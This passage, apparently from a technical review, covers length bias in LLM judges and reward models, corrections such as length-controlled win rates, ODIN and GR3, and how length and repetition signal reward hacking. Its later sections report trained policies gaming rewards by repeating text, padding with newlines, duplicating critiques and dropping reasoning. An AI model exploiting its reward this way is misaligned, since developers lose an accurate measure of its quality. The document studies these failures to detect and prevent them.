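The function logistic(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The θ terms represent the general quality of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a moderately large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently.

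The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions over all the instructions with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose that two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives that model a raw win rate of 68%. Without the length term, its win rate is 50%.

Length control made AlpacaEval much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model, a GPT-4 preview, to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. With length control, the win rates ranged only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

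The rankings changed as well. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers moved up 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest losses were among open models that had gone through reward training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias, whether or not they intended to.

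After the correction for length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but the result is based on 38 models, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Closer agreement with the Arena also doesn't prove that the correction removed a bias, because the Arena's voters may favour longer responses too.

Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The model's score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%, or to 12.2% when they limited the size of φ. A simpler correction, which averages the separate win rates for longer and shorter answers, was far more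 vulnerable. Like the non-length reward gain, it sorts answers into bins by length, and both become unreliable when a bin contains few answers.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes need a similar correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks its chatbots. Besides a score for each model, the regression estimates a coefficient for each of four style features: length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature starts from

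(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative. A 20-token difference comes to 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

LMSYS scaled the features to make their coefficients comparable and estimated coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An increase of one unit in the scaled length feature therefore raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 56%. When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone produced most of Grok-2-mini's fall but only two of the five places GPT-4o-mini lost.

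The site, now called Arena, still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has defaulted to the ranking without style control since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 the company added two more corrections to the four leaderboards' regressions after finding biases in a new source of votes. One corrects for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when its maker also wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

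The preference for length persists with newer models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in votes up to July 2025. On a separate leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

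### When the correction removes real quality

These regressions estimate how models would compare if their answers were equally long, but users read the answers at their actual length. If one model's answers are longer because they include an exception that the other model's answers leave out, setting the length term to zero removes the value of that exception from the estimate.

In the earlier example, length control lowered a win rate from 68% to 50%. If half of the length effect in the regression came from useful information and half from judge bias, removing only the bias would leave a length term of 0.38 and a win rate of 59%. We can't determine the right split from the votes alone, because the regression shows only that longer answers tend to win.

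LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. The same problem can arise within one model's answers. If a model writes longer answers on subjects it is good at, those answers will win more often, and the regression will count part of the effect of that skill as an effect of length.

Loading time is a useful comparison because nobody values a delay in itself. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and suggested that users may associate waiting with more careful thought. However, models with extended thinking are slower, and they did better on difficult prompts in the same data. When Scale AI controlled for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking dropped from 2nd place to 7th. Some of that drop may be because the adjustment also removed a real benefit of thinking for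 longer.

It could also be a mistake to dismiss the whole gain from length as judge bias. With length control, the GPT-4 preview's concise answers still had a win rate of only 41.9% against its ordinary ones. The concise answers may have left out something useful, or the regression may have removed only part of the judge's bias. Hu and colleagues' comparisons with human raters give some support to the first explanation, since concise answers still usually lost to references in the same length range.

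Length bias can be tested more cleanly on questions with known answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's length bias as its accuracy when the correct answer is the longer one minus its accuracy when the correct answer is the shorter one. A judge that scores 85% when the longer answer is correct and 60% when the shorter one is correct has a bias of 25 points. Choosing a long answer that is correct doesn't count as bias. The paper measures a preference for informative answers separately, because more informative answers are usually longer. The test doesn't work for open-ended advice, which has no answer key.

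### Newer models

Recent studies mostly use corrected win rates instead of repeating the calculation with length bins. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites Singhal and colleagues' work as the clearest precedent for an apparent quality gain that is mostly due to length. It also notes that the evidence comes entirely from chat models trained on preferences, and that nobody had tested for the same effect in vision-language models.

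Length explains much less of the gain in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which trained policies against a reward model on different kinds of prompts and measured their answers on AlpacaEval. The starting model's answers averaged 668 tokens, compared with 400 for the policy trained only on mathematics prompts and 729 for the one trained only on chat prompts. Training on more open-ended prompts led to longer answers, but only the chat policy's answers were longer than the starting model's. The policies also improved on length-controlled win rates.

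On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, controlling for length and formatting lowered the win rates of the policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. Length and formatting therefore don't explain why some policies ranked above others. But the starting model has no score with these controls, so these figures can't show how much of the policies' improvement over it came from length.

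Longer answers can also keep their advantage after a correction. *GIFT* (2025) compares a new training method with GRPO on two Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Mean tokens, GRPO | Mean tokens, GIFT | Length-controlled win rate, GRPO | Length-controlled win rate, GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,203 | 4,291 | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,369 | 3,327 | 53.1% | 61.4% |

The paper treats the corrected win rates as confirmation that the quality gain is real. They are good evidence that length was not the only difference, but the 7-billion-parameter result needs some caution because its answers were nearly twice as long as the baseline's. If few were close to the baseline's length, the regression had to estimate the equal-length result from much longer answers. Training without growth in length avoids this problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a modified reward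 raised Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 while mean length barely changed.

For models that reason before answering, the length bins should use only the text that the reward model scored, with the length of the reasoning reported separately. When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) against a reward model, responses lengthened rapidly, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, and the reward model scored only the final answer. The extra reasoning tokens could not have raised the score directly. Sorting such responses by total length could attribute a reward gain to length even if the final answers had not grown longer.

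## Whether correcting for length cures the problem or moves it

If a reward model gives extra points for length, a developer can subtract them. Answers then usually get shorter, but training still favours whatever else raises the score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that the policy may start exploiting another feature that the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone. The outcome depends largely on how the correction works.

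### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction charges a fixed price for each token:

corrected reward = r − λL

Suppose a model is trained on r − λL, where r is the original reward, L is the response length in tokens and λ is the penalty per token. If r is too high by α for each token, the penalty changes the rise in mean length at the closed-form optimum from ασ²/β to (α − λ)σ²/β. Setting λ equal to α removes the rise, and a larger λ makes answers shorter than the reference model's.

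In practice nobody knows α. Singhal and colleagues set the size of the penalty from the spread of the rewards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that the right size also depends on how reward and length vary together, which keeps changing as the policy changes, so they tuned λ by hand. The penalty improved answers at a given length, but less than their own method did.

A fixed price also treats a request for a date and a request for a proof alike. Some penalties therefore compare each response with others to the same prompt. One formula, from the developers of the Kimi k1.5 model, adds this to the reward of a correct answer:

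0.5 − (L − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

The shortest response in the group gains half a point if it is correct, and the longest loses half a point. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but doesn't gain any for being short.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares several length penalties on mathematics problems. After 800 training steps, ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 on AIME 2024 and 87.2 on the easier MATH500. A limit of 4,000 tokens lowered the AIME score to 32.5 but left MATH500 at 86.5. A penalty on correct answers that were long for their group lowered MATH500 to 60.5 but left AIME at 41.3. Either penalty could therefore have seemed harmless to someone who checked only one benchmark. Training with the Kimi formula collapsed.

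### Multiplying instead of subtracting

The paper attributes such failures partly to subtraction, because a policy can make up for a wrong answer by being brief. Its own method, GR3 (group relative reward rescaling), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

corrected reward = R × 1 ÷ (1 + k × L ÷ average length in the group)

R is the original reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k sets the strength of the length penalty. With k = 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%.

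Suppose a correct answer is three times the average length and a wrong one is a tenth of it. If the penalty subtracts 0.4 for each multiple of the average length, the correct answer scores −0.2 and the wrong one −0.04, so training favours the wrong one. Under GR3, the correct answer scores about 0.50 and the wrong one 0. When every answer in a group is wrong, GR3 scores them all zero, so GRPO has no length differences to magnify.

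If k is too large, even a very good answer of ordinary length can score below the group's average, and training then makes it less likely. The researchers therefore measured, early in training, how often a top-scoring answer of average length would stay at or above the group's mean corrected reward. They chose the largest k for which it almost always would. With k = 1, responses became much shorter but were little better than the starting model's.

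For chat, they trained Qwen3 models against a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
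| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

With length correction, the 8-billion-parameter model improved at least as much on Arena-Hard-Auto as it did with ordinary GRPO, without the latter's extra 1,165 tokens per answer. Both benchmarks use language models as judges, so the scores might not reveal a fault that the judges share with the reward model.

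A program that checks answers is harder to exploit. When the group trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student on mathematics, GRPO raised its AIME 2024 score from 52.4 to 57.1 and cut its mean response length from 13,213 tokens to 11,079. GR3 raised the score to 60.1 and cut the length to 7,923 tokens. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, GR3 scored slightly lower than GRPO, 41.6 against 42.4, but used about a third fewer tokens.

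### Removing length from the reward model

The other main approach is to retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer depend on length. *ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (the length head). Their sum goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, so together they must still predict which answer people preferred. A second loss separates them:

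|correlation of Q with L| − correlation of the length head with L

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. A third loss, the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights, pushes the heads to use different features of the text. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

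The researchers trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. In test pairs where people preferred the longer answer, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Where they preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still worse than guessing.

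Based on these figures, the quality head chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. The correlation had almost vanished, but most of the tendency to choose the longer answer remained. This is possible because the correlation is calculated across answers to many prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

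A correlation of zero also rules out only a straight-line relationship. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore let a small network learn the shape of the bias. They first train an ordinary reward model. They then train the small network, f, which sees only the length of a response, to maximise

|correlation of r with f(L)|

Finally, they retrain the reward model to minimise its usual ranking loss plus the same correlation. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps each, so that f can capture any remaining length bias.

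The fitted curve of reward against length rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep lowering the scores of long answers after the length bonus had stopped growing. The correction raised the accuracy of the reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B from 56.9% to 65.7% when people had preferred the shorter answer, but lowered it from 80.7% to 73.6% when they had preferred the longer one.

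Wang, Zhao and colleagues take a more general approach, causal regularisation, in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025). Ideally, a reward would stay the same if only the length of an answer changed. Testing this directly would require a shorter version of each answer that was identical in every other respect, which is hard to produce. The group instead sorts answers into bins by length and trains the reward model to minimise

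ranking loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(rewards in one bin, rewards in the other)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are, using the function whose average differs most between them. With a suitable family of functions, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it detects differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean.

Matching distributions is necessary for the ideal but doesn't guarantee it, and it can remove real differences in quality from the reward. Suppose that 50% of short answers and 80% of long ones are correct. A reward model that judged only correctness would score long answers higher on average, and the regulariser would penalise it for that. The other two methods carry the same risk when good answers tend to be longer. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that compares preferred answers only with other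 preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones, which should preserve more of the difference in quality.

### Reward models that now disfavour verbose answers

Some developers have already overcorrected for length. *One Bias After Another*, also led by Fein and Lamparth, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers took a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model expand the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model unaffected by verbosity would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the expansion.

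The paper's correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers h from which it computes a score. The researchers average h over the verbose correct solutions, subtract its average over the concise ones and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from every response's activations:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

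The score is usually a weighted sum w · h, in which case the correction subtracts (w · p)(p · h) from it. The term w · p is positive in a reward model that rewards verbosity and negative in one that penalises it, so the same operation can correct either bias. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
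|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model was no better than chance on concise solutions, so its 83.7% accuracy on verbose ones came from their length. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The paper links this to training data that the models' developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity. Errors introduced in the rewriting could explain some of the lower scores. But the length correction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four models, which suggests that verbosity was the main cause.

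This is consistent with the positive correlations between length and reward that the paper reports for newer models. Across the varied prompts of the benchmark RewardBench2, the correlation between Skywork-Llama-8B's scores and length was 0.267 before the correction and 0.305 after it. Judged by that correlation alone, the correction would seem to have worsened the length bias.

Mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The group also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses to the same prompt. On mathematics problems, the mean accuracy of the chosen responses rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from the older model.

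### A penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty in full training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using the same Skywork-Llama-8B reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward per 100 tokens and tried λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, for a total of 12 runs of 600 steps.

They then tested the policies' knowledge with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last row of the table gives the chance that the model stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one.

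| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the damage. With λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy, confidence and calibration were all statistically significant. With λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were in the same direction but too small to be certain. The group also found no significant change in sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

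The researchers' explanation is that hedging adds tokens and that reward models score it lower anyway. *One Bias After Another* supports the second part. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the same reward model scored a correct answer that began with "I'm not entirely sure" above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A penalty that discourages hedging therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as the reward.

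The evidence that the pressure moved to confidence is weaker than the evidence of harm. Stated confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the added overconfidence came from the model being wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the policy refused more questions. The 41% estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

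The experiment also had little growth in length to correct. Training limited responses to 256 tokens, and without a penalty they lengthened by only 12 tokens on average. Both penalties made answers shorter than the starting model's. GR3 kept Qwen3-8B's answers close to their original length, while ordinary GRPO doubled their length. The harm may therefore come from forcing answers below their natural length, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about corrections that only stop answers from growing.

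### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, to confirm that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still gives the better answer a higher score. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can establish that the correction will improve a policy, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer.

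The closed-form optimum shows why. It only reweights the reference model's answers, so features that go together in those answers rise and fall together in training. Suppose the reward overpays by α per token and otherwise ignores length. If length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the reference model's answers, removing the bonus changes the policy's mean confidence by

−α × (covariance of length and confidence) ÷ β

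This example uses the earlier invented values of α = 0.002, β = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 50 tokens for length, and adds a standard deviation of 10 points for confidence. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.4, the covariance is −200 and the correction raises mean confidence by 8 points. With a correlation of +0.4 it lowers mean confidence by 8 points, and with no correlation it leaves mean confidence unchanged. The same reasoning applies to true quality. Removing the bonus lowers quality if longer answers in the reference model are better, and raises it if they are worse.

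These correlations belong to the reference model's answers, and the test set usually contains answers from other models. The proof constructs four reference models and keeps the test set, reward model and correction the same. Every test score is then identical in all four cases, but training leads to four different results:

| Result | True quality | Other features the reward overrates |
|---|---|---|
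| Successful correction | Rises | Unchanged |
| Contaminated success | Rises | Shift |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | Shift |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |

The theorem shows that a good test score can't guarantee a good policy, but test scores can still be useful. In an experiment the paper cites, the test accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of PPO.

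*Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by Zeyu Huang and others, estimates how reward varies with length across a whole set of answers and subtracts the fitted curve. Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model's mild bias towards longer answers became a stronger bias towards shorter ones, with its correlation changing from +0.065 to −0.138.

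This can happen when prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high scores. The high scores then appear in the fitted curve as an effect of length, so the correction subtracts points from every long answer, including on prompts where length had made no difference. The effects here were mostly small. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval against the uncorrected selection was between 48.2% and 51.2%, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points with one reward model.

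### What thirty methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, most of which dealt at least partly with length. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting after the correction. Two of those five results come from the group's own re-tests, and one involves the method from *One Bias After Another*. Twelve other works reported better answers after the correction, and the remaining 13 did not isolate its effect on answer quality.

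None of the 30 methods has enough evidence behind it to show that it corrected for length without substituting another overrated feature. Showing this would require measuring the other features that the reward might overrate, and no work measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers. The finding partly reflects how strict the new standard is. For most of the methods, substitution remains possible, but no one has found it.

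The proposed remedy is to measure the answers the policy produces. A developer would train one policy with the correction and one without, or use each reward for best-of-n selection, and compare the outputs. The comparison should cover at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues used only one reference model in their own training experiment, but they recommend repeating the comparison with two from different families, since the proof shows how much can depend on that choice.

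They also recommend reporting how the correction changes the spread of the rewards. Halving every reward doesn't change any rankings, but it has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. A correction that reduces the spread can therefore make answers shorter just by weakening the training.

If quality falls, applying only part of the correction can help explain why. If some fraction of it improves on the uncorrected policy, the full correction was too strong, but if no fraction helps, the correction has probably removed something useful. This procedure covers only the features on the developer's list, so a policy could pass every check on length, confidence and sycophancy while learning to invent quotations. An independent audit found that the same Skywork reward model overrates invented quotations.

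### Where corrections have held up

The developers of these methods can reply that many corrected policies produced better answers. *ODIN* compared policies whose answers had about the same average length, so that neither people nor GPT-4 could prefer one merely for being longer. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths. At every length, they preferred the policy trained on the quality head to the one trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Scores on four benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, reading and truthfulness stayed level or improved.

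Those benchmarks are less reassuring than they seem. The knowledge test was MMLU, and MMLU scores also stayed level in the Llama experiment while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. According to Lamparth and colleagues, two later attempts failed to reproduce *ODIN*'s advantage over an uncorrected policy, though one did not match response lengths and the other may have been a faulty training run.

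Shen and colleagues trained their small, length-focused reward model alongside the main one to absorb the length bias, then discarded it before PPO. The resulting policy gave shorter answers than the uncorrected policy, yet people preferred them 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

Zhao and colleagues used their corrected reward model to relabel 8,000 comparisons and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with DPO. The trained policy had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2% against the model it started from, and its answers averaged 174 tokens. The figures were 58.6% and 254 tokens with an ordinary reward model, and 57.7% and 227 tokens with a linear length penalty. Scores for conversation and for following instructions also rose. The evidence from trained policies is mixed for causal regularisation. The basic version reduced bias and improved accuracy on film and restaurant reviews, but the version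 that treats preferred and rejected answers separately lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points.

A study by Yuyan Bu and others tested different corrections on the same data and starting model. Balancing the comparisons by length, as Singhal and colleagues had done, cut the policy's answers to 125 tokens, below the starting model's 198. GPT-4o preferred these answers to those of the uncorrected policy 25% of the time and preferred the uncorrected ones 45% of the time. The study's own method keeps a separate length score and learns how heavily to weight it for each prompt. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy, and won 37% of comparisons while losing 28%.

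The correction that allowed for prompts needing longer answers therefore did better than the one that tried to remove the effect of length everywhere. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same difficulty, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

Developers can also correct several biases at once. When *One Bias After Another* removed the direction for hedging from the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, the model scored the hedged correct answer above the plainly stated wrong one 68.1% of the time, up from 26.5%. Repeating the Llama experiment with both this correction and the length penalty would test the substitution account. If a reward for confidence caused the loss of accuracy, most of the loss should disappear.

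## How reliably repetition and length reveal reward hacking

Developers can monitor length and repetition during training to detect reward hacking, but this test can miss reward hacking or raise false alarms. To tell real reward hacking from a false alarm, they need a separate measure of held-out quality, based on prompts and scores that played no part in training.

### Padding on problems the policy cannot solve

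Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, describe one of the clearest cases of response length revealing reward hacking. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long solutions from another model, then trained it with PPO on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew until many hit the token limit, and accuracy collapsed.

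They replaced the simple reward with one that depends on length as well as correctness:

reward = r_end + ½ × (r_start − r_end) × (1 + cos(πx))

Here x is the response's length as a fraction of the limit, r_start is the reward for an empty response, and r_end is the reward just short of the limit. For correct answers, r_start was 2 and r_end was 1, which favours shorter responses. For wrong answers, r_start was −10 and r_end was 0, to encourage longer reasoning on problems the policy was likely to get wrong. A response that reached the limit scored −10.

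| Length, as a share of the limit | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.98 | −9.76 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 90% | 1.02 | −0.24 |
| Reaches the limit | −10 | −10 |

This cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable, and benchmark scores improved. But with enough training, the policy began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. Lengthening a wrong answer from 10% to 90% of the length limit raises the reward by 9.5 points, while replacing it with a correct answer of the original length raises the reward by 11.7. Padding therefore adds about 80% as much reward as solving the problem, and is far easier.

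Repetition was the useful sign of this reward hacking. Length alone could not have exposed it, because the reward deliberately encouraged longer responses to hard questions. The share of truncated responses need not have risen either, since padding gets the most reward when it stops just before the length limit. Yeo and colleagues also found that the word "alternatively", which often introduces a new approach, became less frequent.

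### A penalty on the repeated tokens

Yeo and colleagues then added an n-gram penalty. A program scans the response and records every run of 40 tokens. When a run occurs again, each of its 40 tokens receives −0.05. The first copy receives no penalty, but an exact second copy of a 400-token passage receives a total penalty of 20 points, more than any amount of extra length can add to the reward.

PPO can also concentrate the penalty on tokens near the repetition. It does this by multiplying the penalty by a discount factor γ for each token of distance. With γ = 1, the penalty counts equally against every earlier token. With γ = 0.99, a token 500 places earlier receives only 0.7% of the penalty. Yeo and colleagues gave the penalty its own γ and did not discount the reward for correctness.

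| Discount on the penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

A slight discount gave the best result on three of the four benchmarks, but a stronger one did worse than no discount on three of them, so the evidence for placing the blame very locally is modest.

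The more important comparison is between two runs with the cosine reward, one with the repetition penalty and one without. The policy trained with the penalty scored better on the benchmarks and wrote shorter responses. This suggests that much of the repeated text had not improved the answers, although the comparison covers only one starting model. The group also found that the incentive to pad responses was stronger when training accuracy was low, so harder training problems needed a stronger penalty.

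The count of "alternatively" was an ambiguous sign because the word became rarer in one failure and more common in another. It became more common when Yeo and colleagues applied a discount of 0.99 to the correctness reward as well, because the policy abandoned approaches too quickly. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below the level before reward training.

### Repeated critiques and blank lines

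A model that judges other models' answers can also learn to repeat itself. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise two answers and then choose the better one. A wrong choice earned 0, while a correct one earned 1 point plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments were similar enough to those in a human critique.

One model was trained to write critiques similar to a human's, with similarity first measured by recall, the share of the human's arguments that also appeared in the model's critique. Adding arguments can never reduce recall, and the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. In this case length was a better sign of reward hacking than repetition, because the extra arguments did not have to repeat one another.

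They then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's arguments that match the human's. This worked at first, but late in longer runs the model began repeating identical critiques. Responses became extremely long and the bonus rose, but the model chose the better answer less often.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how the copies raised the score, but a simple miscount would be enough. Suppose a human makes two arguments and the model makes four, one of which matches. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the model writes its matching argument six times and the judge counts every copy, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. As a remedy, the group told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

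The total reward can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a correct choice earns 1 point and the bonus adds another. A model that is right 80% of the time and earns the bonus on half of its correct choices averages 1.20 points. If its accuracy falls to 75% but it earns the bonus on 80% of its correct choices, the average rises to 1.35. Plotting accuracy and the bonus separately would show the drop in accuracy.

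In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts, with a reward for reasoning of at least a certain length. Some policies padded their reasoning with newline characters instead of words, or repeated the same reasoning step. This usually happened early in training, and some runs never recovered.

The padded responses could have had exactly the length the developers wanted. For example, a response with 60 ordinary tokens and 90 newlines just reaches the 150 tokens needed for the full length reward. If each newline is a separate token, rep-4 is about 0.59, so the repetition is obvious. A monitor that splits text into words would discard the newlines and detect nothing unusual. Sinha and colleagues reduced the problem by giving half the length reward at 100 tokens, so that the policy could lengthen its reasoning gradually,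 and by withholding the length reward from responses with more than five newlines in a row.

### Exploits that make responses shorter

A check that flags only rising length would miss reward hacking that makes responses shorter. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained models to decide whether posts broke the company's rules. When the reward depended only on the final label, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. It ended up writing a brief or empty explanation followed by "True" or "False".

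The measured rate of factual errors fell during training, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the shorter text. If 10% of a model's factual claims are false, an explanation with 20 claims has an 88% chance of containing at least one error, while one with four claims has a 34% chance. Shortening the explanations therefore more than halves the share that contain an error, without making the claims more reliable. As a result, a quality score that counts errors per response can improve when responses collapse into short text, even though it should detect that collapse.

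Response length can also rise and then fall within one run. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two research ideas would work better. After about 23,000 training steps, its responses suddenly became much longer and its reward dropped. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. The model had learned to give its verdict in the required format without any reasoning. Someone watching only for long responses would have thought the problem was over when the model had just started exploiting the reward.

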